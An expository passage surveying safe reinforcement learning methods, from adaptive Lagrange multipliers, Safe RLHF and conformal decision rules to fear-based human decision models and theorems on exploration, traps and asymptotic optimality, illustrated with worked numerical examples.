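An adaptive weight is not always better than a fixed one. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared them on a mathematical test function with 200 variables and a route-planning problem with 60. The fixed weight did as well or better on both. The paper explains that early estimates of whether a solution meets the constraints are noisy, and an adaptive weight reacts to the noise. These were optimisation problems without a learning agent, but an agent's first cost estimates are also noisy.

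*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) still has the designer set the weight by hand, but makes its value matter less. The safety term is zero for any policy that never causes harm, so the weight cannot change which harmless policy the agent prefers. The weight still affects how strongly training steers the agent away from harm.

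Even an adaptive weight may depend on a manual search. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the multiplier has a ceiling that the experimenters set separately for each environment. They tried the same eight fixed weights as before and chose the largest one before the agent's return fell to 75% or less of its value at λ = 0. They also used this ceiling as the step size.

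### Observers and regularised multipliers

A newer approach estimates what is disturbing the cost instead of waiting for the excesses to add up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow it from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They treat everything that makes the cost drift, from noisy measurements to the policy's own learning, as a single unknown disturbance. A component called an observer continually estimates this disturbance, and the update adjusts λ to cancel it.

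They also replace the fixed budget with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the budget, d. If harm starts out steady at 10, the budget is 5 and the designer sets the tightening speed to 0.1 per round, the target is 8.7 after 10 rounds, 7.0 after 20 and 5.2 after 50. This prevents λ from jumping at the start, but it does so by allowing harm above the budget for dozens of rounds.

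Zhang and colleagues prove that the PID update is a special case of their method. In their experiments, the method cut the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by 89% and average cost by 67%. A designer should expect smaller reductions on a typical task. The method also still needs some tuning. Its stability guarantee holds if the observer reacts faster than a minimum speed, which depends on how sharply the disturbance can change, and the designer has to estimate that.

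*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different weakness. For a policy with cost c and budget d, the part of the objective that depends on λ is λ · (d − c). This is linear in λ, so its minimum is at λ = 0 if the policy is within the budget and at the highest permitted λ if it is not. Setting λ to the minimum therefore makes it jump between these two extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control. The usual method of updating λ in small steps avoids such jumps, but λ can still oscillate.

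Adding a regularising term, λ²/(2β), makes the objective quadratic in λ instead of linear. The best λ is then β times the amount by which harm exceeds the budget, so a small violation brings a small weight. However, a mixture of idle and fast is stable only at λ = 1, and λ stays at 1 only while harm is 1/β above the budget.

To correct this, Yu and colleagues add a second average of the cost, which gives more weight to runs that score highly, where the score is reward minus the penalty. λ can then rise before the ordinary average reaches the budget. When training settles, the two averages add up to d + λ/β. In the mixture of idle and fast, all runs score the same at λ = 1, so both averages equal the harm c. This gives 2c = 5 + 1/β, so harm settles at 5 units when β = 0.2 and at 7.5 when β = 0.1.

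The method therefore needs no step size for the multiplier, but whether the agent meets the budget now depends on β. Yu and colleagues derive a formula for the value of β that makes the result exact. The formula contains the optimal multiplier, which training was supposed to find, so in practice a designer has to choose β by experiment. They tested the method on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see their surroundings through a camera. In 6 of 18 settings, the agents earned more reward than a human baseline while keeping their average cost within the budget.

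### A separate weight for each situation

A single multiplier λ cannot enforce a limit that applies separately in each place. Suppose a robot crosses an open hall and a narrow aisle, and may cause at most 2 units of harm in each. Full speed gains 4 points and causes 1 unit of harm in the hall, while in the aisle it gains 40 points and causes 8 units. The robot should go fast in the hall and slowly in the aisle. But it slows down in the aisle only if λ is above 5, and any λ above 4 also slows it down in the hall.

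*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a neural network to give each state its own λ. Such networks oscillate more than a single multiplier. Raising λ near a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states, and when the policy changes, the network may lose the penalty for a state that is still dangerous.

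Zhang and colleagues make two changes to stabilise the network. The first is an additional penalty on the squared excess, which takes effect immediately, before the multipliers have adjusted. The second is to train the network to reproduce a target for each state, equal to the old λ plus a multiple of the excess and never below 0. Ordinary updates adjust the network's parameters directly, which distorts the size of the step in λ. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and report better safety and higher returns than existing methods.

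*EigenSafe* (2025) reached a different practical conclusion. In theory, its multiplier should also depend on the state and the action, but the experiments used a single number, which grew large enough to enforce the constraints. The hall and the aisle show how both findings can be true. A single λ above 5 keeps the robot within its limits everywhere but makes it needlessly slow in the hall.

### Helpful and harmless language models

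*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a multiplier to train a language model to be both helpful and harmless. The two goals conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, because a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. In ordinary training from human feedback, each person who compares two answers has to decide how much harmlessness counts. For *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers instead ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

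A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The multiplier rose when the average cost was above a threshold the researchers had set, and fell when it was below.

They compared this with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two smallest and the three largest improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting answers worse than those produced with the adaptive multiplier.

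The best fixed weight may lie between the tested values, for instance at 1.5 or 3, so this does not prove that the weight has to change during training. But Spoor and colleagues searched much more finely, and their fixed weights still had the best return within the limit in only 2 of 16 settings. This supports Dai and colleagues' result but does not confirm it for language models, because Spoor and colleagues used robot simulations.

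After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model much more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought new human judgements. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training.

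The multiplier also controls only the harm that the cost model detects. In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe. In the second and third rounds, which included the harder prompts, it classified about 85% correctly.

### What the designer still decides

No update rule can determine what the budget should be. Spoor and colleagues plotted the best return at each level of cost and found that the same change in the budget can affect return a lot or hardly at all. For a robot that earns reward by moving in a circle, return fell steeply as they tightened the budget below about 20, but changed little above that. For a hopping robot, the curve was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again beyond that. They recommend testing each method at several budgets, such as 20 and 150 for the circling robot.

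The multiplier can help with this choice. Where the best policy changes smoothly with the budget, the λ that training settles on is the extra reward that one more unit of permitted harm would bring. If λ settles at 300 points per toppled shelf and the warehouse owner would give up only 100 points to prevent a topple, the budget is too strict.

The designer also has to choose which summary of harm the budget limits. *Saute RL* reports that, in a task with a simulated car, PID had a lower average cost during training than the plain update (13.7 versus 16.7) but a higher cost in the worst 1% of cases (at least 83 versus at least 64). Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint for each answer, but found it hard to enforce and limited the average instead, which lets harmless answers offset a dangerous one.

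The definition of cost can even determine whether training settles. Suppose the designer counts only the harm above 5 units in each run, and sets the budget for this excess to 0. The fast policy now has a cost of 5, and the idle and careful policies have none. With the same step size of 0.06, λ again rises by 0.3 a round, and the agent goes fast for five rounds. By then λ is 1.5, above the 1.4 at which the careful policy overtakes the fast one, so the agent switches to the careful policy. The measured cost now equals the budget of 0, so λ stays at 1.5 and the agent stays careful.

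## Should the weight keep changing after training?

A weight that suits one site can fail at another, as happened when the fast policy's reward rose from 10 units to 12 and the agent switched to it. A Lagrange multiplier has the same weakness if the designer freezes it after training, because it then can't rise in response to harm during use, however severe.

A fixed weight can also go wrong when the rewards stay the same but the danger changes. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) built a gridworld in which an agent harms wildlife on the squares it enters. Wildlife is plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. In a 70-step summer run, an agent with λ fixed at 0.2 caused 88 units of harm, while one that kept adjusting λ caused 61. In winter, the fixed agent caused only 19 units of harm, but it visited just 19 squares and once waited 33 steps in a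 row. The adjusting agent caused 55 units of harm and visited 36 squares.

Over both seasons, the adjusting agent caused slightly more harm in total (116 units against 107). Overman and Bayati defend its winter behaviour by noting that each square held less wildlife, but the harm count already reflects that. The agent's target was to cause some harm on 22.5% of steps in both seasons, so it had no incentive to be gentler in winter than the target required.

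Adjusting λ during use works only if the agent is still using λ to choose its actions, scoring each candidate as its value minus λ times a penalty. A neural network trained at λ = 1.5 has that trade-off built into its parameters, so changing λ afterwards has no effect on it.

### A rule that responds to losses

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) set out in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjusts λ after every step. The agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and applies

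λ ← λ + η · (ℓ − α)

where α is the loss rate that the designer will accept and η is the step size. Lekeufack and colleagues mostly write the rule with the opposite sign, so that a larger λ means a bolder agent. The version here is Overman and Bayati's.

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel one loss. The program updates λ like a Lagrange multiplier, but during use and without retraining.

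Suppose a robot gains 1 point each time it cuts a corner, but always breaks a crate doing so. With the weight λ, cutting the corner scores 1 − λ and going round scores 0, so the robot goes round once λ reaches 1. Starting from λ = 0, it breaks 11 crates in a row, which brings λ to 1.045. It then goes round ten times, λ drops to 0.995, and the robot cuts the corner again. From then on, it breaks one crate every 20 steps.

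The target therefore works as a quota. The robot never stops breaking crates, because it uses up its allowance for as long as doing so increases its reward. Overman and Bayati use an example of the same form to prove that, up to a constant factor, a slow start like these 11 crates is unavoidable with this rule.

### The guarantee and its condition

Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

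If losses stayed above the target, λ would grow without limit. So if λ stays bounded, the average loss will be at or below the target in the long run.

The ceiling comes from a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". There must be a value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or above it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than α, whatever situations the agent meets. The K steps allow for slow reactions, since a moving robot may need several steps to change course. If the initial λ is at most λ_safe + η, λ can never rise above λ_safe + Kη, and so

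average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − initial λ)/η + K) / T

For the robot and the crates, λ_safe and K are both 1, so the bound is 0.05 + 11/T. It allows 16 broken crates in the first 100 steps and 61 in the first 1,000. The robot breaks 15 and 60 in those periods.

This proof uses no world-model or probabilities, and it holds even if an opponent chooses every situation to cause as much trouble as possible. Few results about uncertain agents assume so little about the environment, but the condition can be hard to meet. Overman and Bayati meet it by assuming that the agent always has a harmless baseline action and that the penalty distinguishes every other action from it. A car in fast traffic has no harmless action to fall back on, because stopping is dangerous too.

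The quality of the penalty also affects how much harm the agent causes before λ is high enough. Overman and Bayati show that λ_safe is at most B/κ, where B is the most value the agent can gain by departing from the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Suppose B is 10. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least 5, a λ of 2 is enough, and the rule raises λ from zero to 2 after 22 losses. If some harmful action has a penalty of only 0.5, λ may have to reach 20, which takes 211 losses.

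The rule also depends on somebody reporting the losses. Over T steps, a reporting delay of up to D steps adds at most D/T to the bound, so reports that arrive 50 steps late could add up to 5 percentage points over 1,000 steps, and less over longer runs. Missed losses are worse, because their effect does not fade. If the reports leave out half of all losses, the rule holds the reported rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%.

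### Frequent harms and irreversible ones

The rule suits small, frequent harms. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt and drops more of them as the belt speeds up. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the rule kept the average failure rate within the 5% target and did as well as a controller that knew the true failure rates in advance. A dropped item does little harm, and each drop helps the rule set the belt's speed.

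The same rule offers no protection against a first irreversible harm. Suppose each trip through the warehouse passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in the loading pit, and the robot starts with λ = 1. Every safe trip lowers λ by 0.005, so after 200 of them the rule has removed all the robot's caution, long before a fall is likely. Even with this danger, the robot had a 98% chance of making all 200 trips safely, so its record is very weak evidence that the passage is safe.

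Whether the guarantee holds depends on how the designer counts the fall. If every step in the pit counts as a loss, no value of λ can prevent losses once the robot has fallen in, so the condition fails and the guarantee does not apply. If only the fall counts as a loss, the average loss is 1/T, far below 5%, and the guarantee holds even though the robot is still in the pit.

A designer could set α to 0 and start at λ_safe. The robot would then avoid the fall, but λ would never decrease, so the robot would never test whether a lower weight was enough. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions.

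Long safe periods cause a further problem if λ has no floor. A thousand safe steps would lower λ from 0 to −5. A negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus, and it would take 53 losses in a row to bring λ back to 0. Keeping λ from going below 0 prevents this without weakening the bound. It also limits bursts of harm in the crate example, where no stretch of n steps can then contain more than 0.05n + 11 losses.

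Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a way to set λ before use, from n recorded or simulated decisions. The designer calculates the loss each λ would have produced and picks the least cautious setting whose average loss is at most α − (1 − α)/n. The expected loss of the next decision is then at most α. A target of 5% requires at least 19 examples, none with a loss, and a target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. The method can be used before the first accident, but it assumes that more caution never increases the loss and that the new situation is of the same kind as the recorded ones. A change in conditions can break the second assumption, and such changes are the reason for adjusting λ in use.

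### Pedestrians and text adventures

A test with pedestrians shows how much the step size matters. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area in recorded video of pedestrians. The robot planned its path by weighing progress towards its goal against distance from people's predicted positions, with λ as the weight on distance. The rule adjusted λ to keep the average distance to the nearest person at 2 metres or more.

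With λ fixed at 0, the robot crossed in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone. With a very cautious fixed setting, it never reached the goal. With the rule and a step size of 50, it took 20 seconds and still collided, because λ rose too slowly when people came near. At step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000, it crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds but still came within 1.3 metres of someone, which an average distance of 2 metres permits. This was one scene with one start and one goal, so it shows that the step size can determine whether the robot is safe, but not which step size to use elsewhere.

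Overman and Bayati tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each available action for its value in the game. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty on an action was the total difference between its five scores and those of a baseline action, the one with the fewest ethical violations. This adapts attainable utility preservation to scores of any kind. The rule started at λ = 0 with η = 0.1, and each game lasted 100 steps. The table gives averages over ten runs.

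| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| λ = 0 throughout | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were closer to the targets than the proof guarantees. At the 5% target in the first game, λ peaked at about 0.8, for which the bound allows a violation rate of up to 13% after 100 steps. Compared with no penalty, the 15% target didn't reduce reward in the first game but reduced it by a fifth in the second.

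These percentages depend on the judgments of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which identified violations in separate calls using the benchmark's categories. Any violation it overlooked did not raise λ or appear in the table. The loss also counted only avoidable violations, those beyond what the least harmful action available at that moment would have caused. An agent whose earlier actions lead to a situation where every option is bad therefore has no loss for choosing the least bad one. Like the harm rate of Li and colleagues, this loss compares actions one step at a time, so it can miss the action that caused the problem.

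### Adapting across episodes with a frozen network

A designer can also add an adjustable weight to a trained neural network without changing its parameters. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called A-Lag. During training, an extra output of the network learns to predict the immediate cost of each action. In use, the agent multiplies the network's probability for each action by e^(−λ · predicted cost), where λ is the weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely at first and one has a predicted cost 1 unit higher, the agent picks that one 27% of the time at λ = 1 and 5% at λ = 3.

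In each new task λ starts at 0, and the program updates it after every episode as it would a Lagrange multiplier in training. The agent also takes its own history as input, so it can adapt through both λ and that history. For a fixed history, raising λ can never raise the predicted cost of the next action. The real cost of an episode can still rise, because different actions lead to different situations and the network predicts only one step ahead. The method therefore does not guarantee that the agent will meet the budget.

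The experimenters compared A-Lag with Safe AD, the same kind of network without the multiplier, on two gridworld and navigation families and on two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Ant, with a hidden speed limit. A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments. Its final return was also lower in four of them, by 5 to 7% in three and by 18% in Ant.

In Ant, A-Lag and Safe AD exceeded the budget by the same amount when averaged over all episodes, but A-Lag did so less often (18% of episodes against 36%) and by more each time (about 12 units against 6). In HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD (16% against 12%), but by less.

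Comparing A-Lag with the same network at λ = 0 isolates the effect of the multiplier. Adjusting λ made violations less frequent in all five environments and lowered the average cost in four. In Ant, it reduced the share of episodes over budget only from 21% to 18% and raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23, so most of A-Lag's advantage there came from something other than the changing weight. The adaptive weight led to a lower average cost than fixed weights above 0 in four environments, but to a higher cost and a higher return in Ant.

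In every environment, violations dropped after the first episode. λ starts at 0, so the first episode has no extra protection, and the agent loses λ's accumulated value when it moves to the next task.

### Fear as a second value system

People and animals also have to explore without getting badly hurt. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, call this the safety-efficiency dilemma, and model it with two learning systems. The instrumental system learns Q, the long-run value of each action, with reward and pain in a single currency. The Pavlovian fear system learns only V_p, the pain to expect in a situation, and adds an urge to withdraw. The person then scores the actions as follows:

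- withdrawing: (1 − ω) · Q + ω · V_p
- anything else: (1 − ω) · Q

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Dividing both lines by 1 − ω shows that fear counts ω/(1 − ω) times as much as ordinary value, so this ratio plays the same role as λ. It is 0.11 at ω = 0.1, 1 at ω = 0.5 and 9 at ω = 0.9.

Pain counts twice here, because Q already includes it. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a single system with a stronger response to punishment might behave similarly. They argue for two systems partly because brain circuits for fear are well known, and partly because a separate memory of pain survives when later rewards outweigh the pain in Q.

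Another rule sets ω, the weight on safety, according to surprise. It keeps a running average of how far outcomes differ from expectations, multiplies it by a constant κ and caps the result at 1. At κ = 6.5, an average surprise of 0.1 gives ω = 0.65. Unlike the conformal rule, this one can reduce caution while harm continues, provided the harm is predictable. A fence that always gives a shock soon stops being surprising, but by then Q, the learned value of touching it, is low enough to keep the person away.

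In the main simulation, an agent crossed a gridworld to a goal worth 1 point, past squares that each inflicted 0.1 points of pain, and one move in ten went astray. Of three fixed weights, 0.5 led to the least pain, but the agent took more steps than with 0.1. With the flexible weight, the agent was almost as safe as with 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. The flexible weight settled at 0.42 because the stray moves never became predictable.

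Mahajan and colleagues chose κ and the speed of averaging by searching in each environment, and they claim only that some setting eases the dilemma. The flexible weight therefore had the advantage of tuning, while the fixed weights took only three values. The average surprise and the expected pain started at 0, so an agent had no fear before its first injury. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that evolution could supply an initial wariness of new things.

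They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. A jellyfish appeared, and the participant had to touch it or pull back, risking a mild electric shock. The jellyfish came in four colours, which called for different responses. In the first half of the 240 trials, two of the colours carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the participant did. In the second half, the right response avoided the shock 80% of the time. If uncertainty drives fear, people should wrongly pull back more often in the first half.

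Participants received 89 shocks on average, fewer than the 120 expected from guessing. The direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of uncertainty. The evidence for a flexible ω comes from fitting models to the data, where it predicted choices and reaction times better than a fixed one. Adding a constant preference for touching or pulling back improved predictions of choices more than making ω flexible did. Uncertainty also only decreased during the experiment, so anything else that fades with practice could produce the same pattern. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would make some colours less predictable over time.

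### When caution stays high

A weight that is never lowered can harm the agent it is meant to protect. In a maze with three routes of varying pain, higher fixed values of ω reduced total pain until ω reached about 0.7. Above that, both pain and the number of steps could increase. The agent tried to stay on painless squares and was slow to learn where the goal was, and stray moves kept pushing it onto painful squares during its long search. In another maze, agents with a high ω settled for a 0.1-point reward because the way to a 1-point reward led through pain.

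Mahajan and colleagues suggest that anxiety and chronic pain may work like this. Someone who avoids moving after an injury never discovers that moving has stopped hurting. In their account, patients may fail to turn fear down once the situation becomes predictable, so therapy should help them tell what they can control from what they cannot. Their experiment included only healthy people, so this remains a hypothesis.

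Mice show a similar pattern. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Risking your Tail*, modelled 26 mice that found an unfamiliar but harmless object in their arena. Nine only ever approached it cautiously, keeping their tails behind their bodies. In the model, a mouse believes that the risk of attack grows with the time it spends at the object. Brave mice begin with a low and flexible estimate of this risk, stay a little longer on later visits, and after ten visits consider the object almost safe. Timid mice begin with a high and rigid estimate and keep every visit short, so they never test the longer stays they fear, and after ten visits their estimate has hardly changed. Shen and Dayan could not tell from behaviour alone whether a timid mouse expected more danger or was more averse to the same danger.

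The conformal rule cannot get stuck in this way, because λ falls after every step without a loss, including steps on which the agent does nothing. Under this rule, a timid mouse would eventually inspect the object, even if the object were a sleeping cat.

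## Can an agent explore everything and stay safe?

If a mouse inspects a sleeping cat, the cat kills it before it can use what it learns, but if it never inspects anything, it may miss something good for the rest of its life. Theorists have proved that no exploration rule lets an agent avoid both outcomes in every environment.

### Two worlds that look the same

To show this, Kosoy pairs her example of a trap with a second environment. In the first, action a gives 1 point per step and action b leads into the trap. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell the environments apart until it acts, and its first action may trap it. The table shows the expected regret over 1,000 steps.

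| First action | a is safe, b is a trap | b is safe, a is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1,000 |
| b | 1,000 | 0 |
| Coin toss between a and b | 500 | 500 |

Whatever probabilities the agent gives the actions, its regret in the two worlds adds up to 1,000, so it loses at least 500 points in one of them. Over N steps it loses at least N/2, so its regret grows in proportion to the horizon. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the example to Marcus Hutter's 2005 work.

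A safety term does not help the agent choose between the two actions, because it penalises both equally at any weight λ. If the agent could also stand still for 0 points, a large enough λ would make it do so, and it would forgo 1,000 points in both worlds.

The example rules out a guarantee that covers both worlds, but an agent with some prior knowledge can still do well on average. If it has good reason to think the first world is 99% likely, it picks a and expects to lose 10 points. Kosoy concludes that agents need prior knowledge to avoid traps. She does not consider this a strong demand for tasks that people can do, since people already have the knowledge, though getting it into the machine is difficult.

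### A weaker goal

Perhaps regret is too strict a standard, because it holds the agent's first mistake against it forever. Lattimore and Hutter proposed a more forgiving one in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far. V^π(h) is the long-run value that its policy π brings from then on, and V\*(h) is the most that any policy could bring from the same point. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

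V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to 0.

Suppose one lever pays out two thirds of the time and another pays out one third of the time. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must pick the better lever with a probability that approaches 1. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep returning to the worse lever forever, as long as the share of time it spends there shrinks toward zero.

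Because V\* is measured from the agent's current position, an agent in a trap still counts as optimal. Aslanides points out in *AIXIjs* (2017) that every policy is asymptotically optimal there. An agent could achieve asymptotic optimality by heading for the nearest trap, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

### Why the agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting even this lenient standard is dangerous. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. This assumption still allows the agent to get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as those rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

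To see how the proof works, suppose a warehouse robot repeatedly drives along a narrow ledge beside the pit, with a 1% chance of falling in each time.

1. Assume that the robot drives along the ledge 20 times and never again, although it keeps passing it.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the 21st drive, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A program that can simulate the real world can also simulate this one, so the robot has to become optimal there too.
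3. The robot never makes the 21st drive. It therefore has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the best policy makes the drive and gets a value of 1. The robot's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, because the real world contains no heaven. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the second world.

The argument works for any number in place of 20, so a strongly asymptotically optimal robot must drive along the ledge infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend it from single actions to action sequences of any length and call the result the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers every course of action a program could specify, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

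The robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 drives and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and the chance approaches 0 as the drives continue. More generally, the theorem shows that any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, from some time on, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it covers only opportunities that keep arising in a positive share of all steps.

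If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world must have lost much of its power if nothing it does could destroy it. They do not apply the word to a chess program, which could never destroy itself. For narrower events, losing access can be harmless. If the foreman fences off the ledge, the robot can no longer fall from it and loses very little.

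### What the theorem rules out

The proof does not depend on what the agent is rewarded for. It therefore still holds if the designer subtracts a penalty for dangerous driving, with any finite weight λ, as long as the real world still has no heaven under the new reward. The agent would have to try the ledge again in case the 21st drive brought the maximum penalised reward. The designer can avoid this result only by no longer requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable world.

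That demand is extreme because it covers even worlds in which an action fails 20 times and then brings permanent bliss. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out all his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. A designer can avoid the argument by excluding such worlds from the start, but this risks excluding the true world.

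The theorem also does not directly apply to any program that people could run, because *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It also puts no limit on how long an agent might survive. If a robot tried the ledge only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its chance of having fallen would not reach one half until step 10⁶⁹. The theorem is therefore better evidence that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal than that machines that explore will soon destroy themselves.

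Simplified versions of the known agents do get into trouble quickly, though. Cohen and colleagues tested three designs:

- Thompson sampling draws one world-model at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again.
- BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time.
- Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

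The test was a 10 × 10 gridworld in which each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave −30 points per step forever. Squares that dispensed reward gave 1 point three quarters of the time and were at least five moves from the start. Over 20 simulations, the agents explored until they fell into traps. They did so even though they initially gave every square a 25% chance of being a trap, which meant that entering an unknown square risked an average loss of 7.5 points per step for a reward of at most 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* says that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

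By contrast, an agent that maximises expected value under its beliefs may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, so exploring is worthwhile. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99% sure that the second action will always give 0. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the first action. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent never finds out and gets only half the available reward from then on.

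Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that never stop. But nothing in the example is dangerous, and this agent stops because exploring no longer seems worth the reward it gives up. In a world with traps, the same agent may walk into one at the first step if its prior beliefs make the trap look unlikely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with a badly chosen prior, the agent that maximises expected value can do almost as badly as the worst possible policy.

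### When mistakes can be undone

Trying everything is a good approach if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment recoverable if, for large t, an agent that follows the worst policy for t steps and then the best one does almost as well from then on as an agent that acted optimally all along. In such an environment, an agent whose expected gap from the optimum goes to 0 also has sublinear regret, if its discounting meets some mild conditions.

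With a constant discount factor, this kind of recovery is hard to achieve. Suppose the worst mistake leaves the robot 50 unrewarded steps away from anything useful. At γ = 0.99, the robot loses about 40% of the remaining value, whether the mistake comes at step 100 or step 1,000,000. The loss shrinks over time only if the agent's horizon grows as it gets older.

Most work on regret makes the simpler assumption that some policy leads from any state to any other. Even then, learning takes time. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) cites a lower bound on regret that is proportional to

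√(D · S · A · T)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. D is the diameter, the time that the longest journey between two states takes on average by the fastest policy. With 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 50 steps, the square root is about 141,000 after a million steps, or 0.14 points per step. After 100 million steps it is 0.014 points per step. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, because the journey out of it never ends.

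Another common assumption is that the agent learns in episodes and returns to its starting state after each one. This is realistic for board games, simulations and a test bay where staff carry a stuck robot back to the start. Kosoy considers both assumptions unacceptable for controlling a spaceship, performing surgery or rescuing people, if a simulation cannot capture every detail of the physical task. Plaut and colleagues add that laboratory training is not enough for a sufficiently general agent, because it will eventually meet situations that the laboratory did not include.

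Designers can sometimes make the assumption true instead of just hoping it is. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that she can recover from most mistakes, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* also studies a form of regret that, like asymptotic optimality, compares the agent only with the best that is achievable from its current state. This allows sublinear bounds without assuming that the agent can recover, but such a bound doesn't help decide whether to let the agent near a pit.

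All these approaches leave the agent to discover dangers by itself. By contrast, Kosoy's own algorithm delegates doubtful actions to an adviser, and Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation described by n numbers and either commits or abstains. Committing means following an existing policy that works in familiar situations. It earns at most 1 point and can lose any amount. If the agent abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have earned. The situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know.

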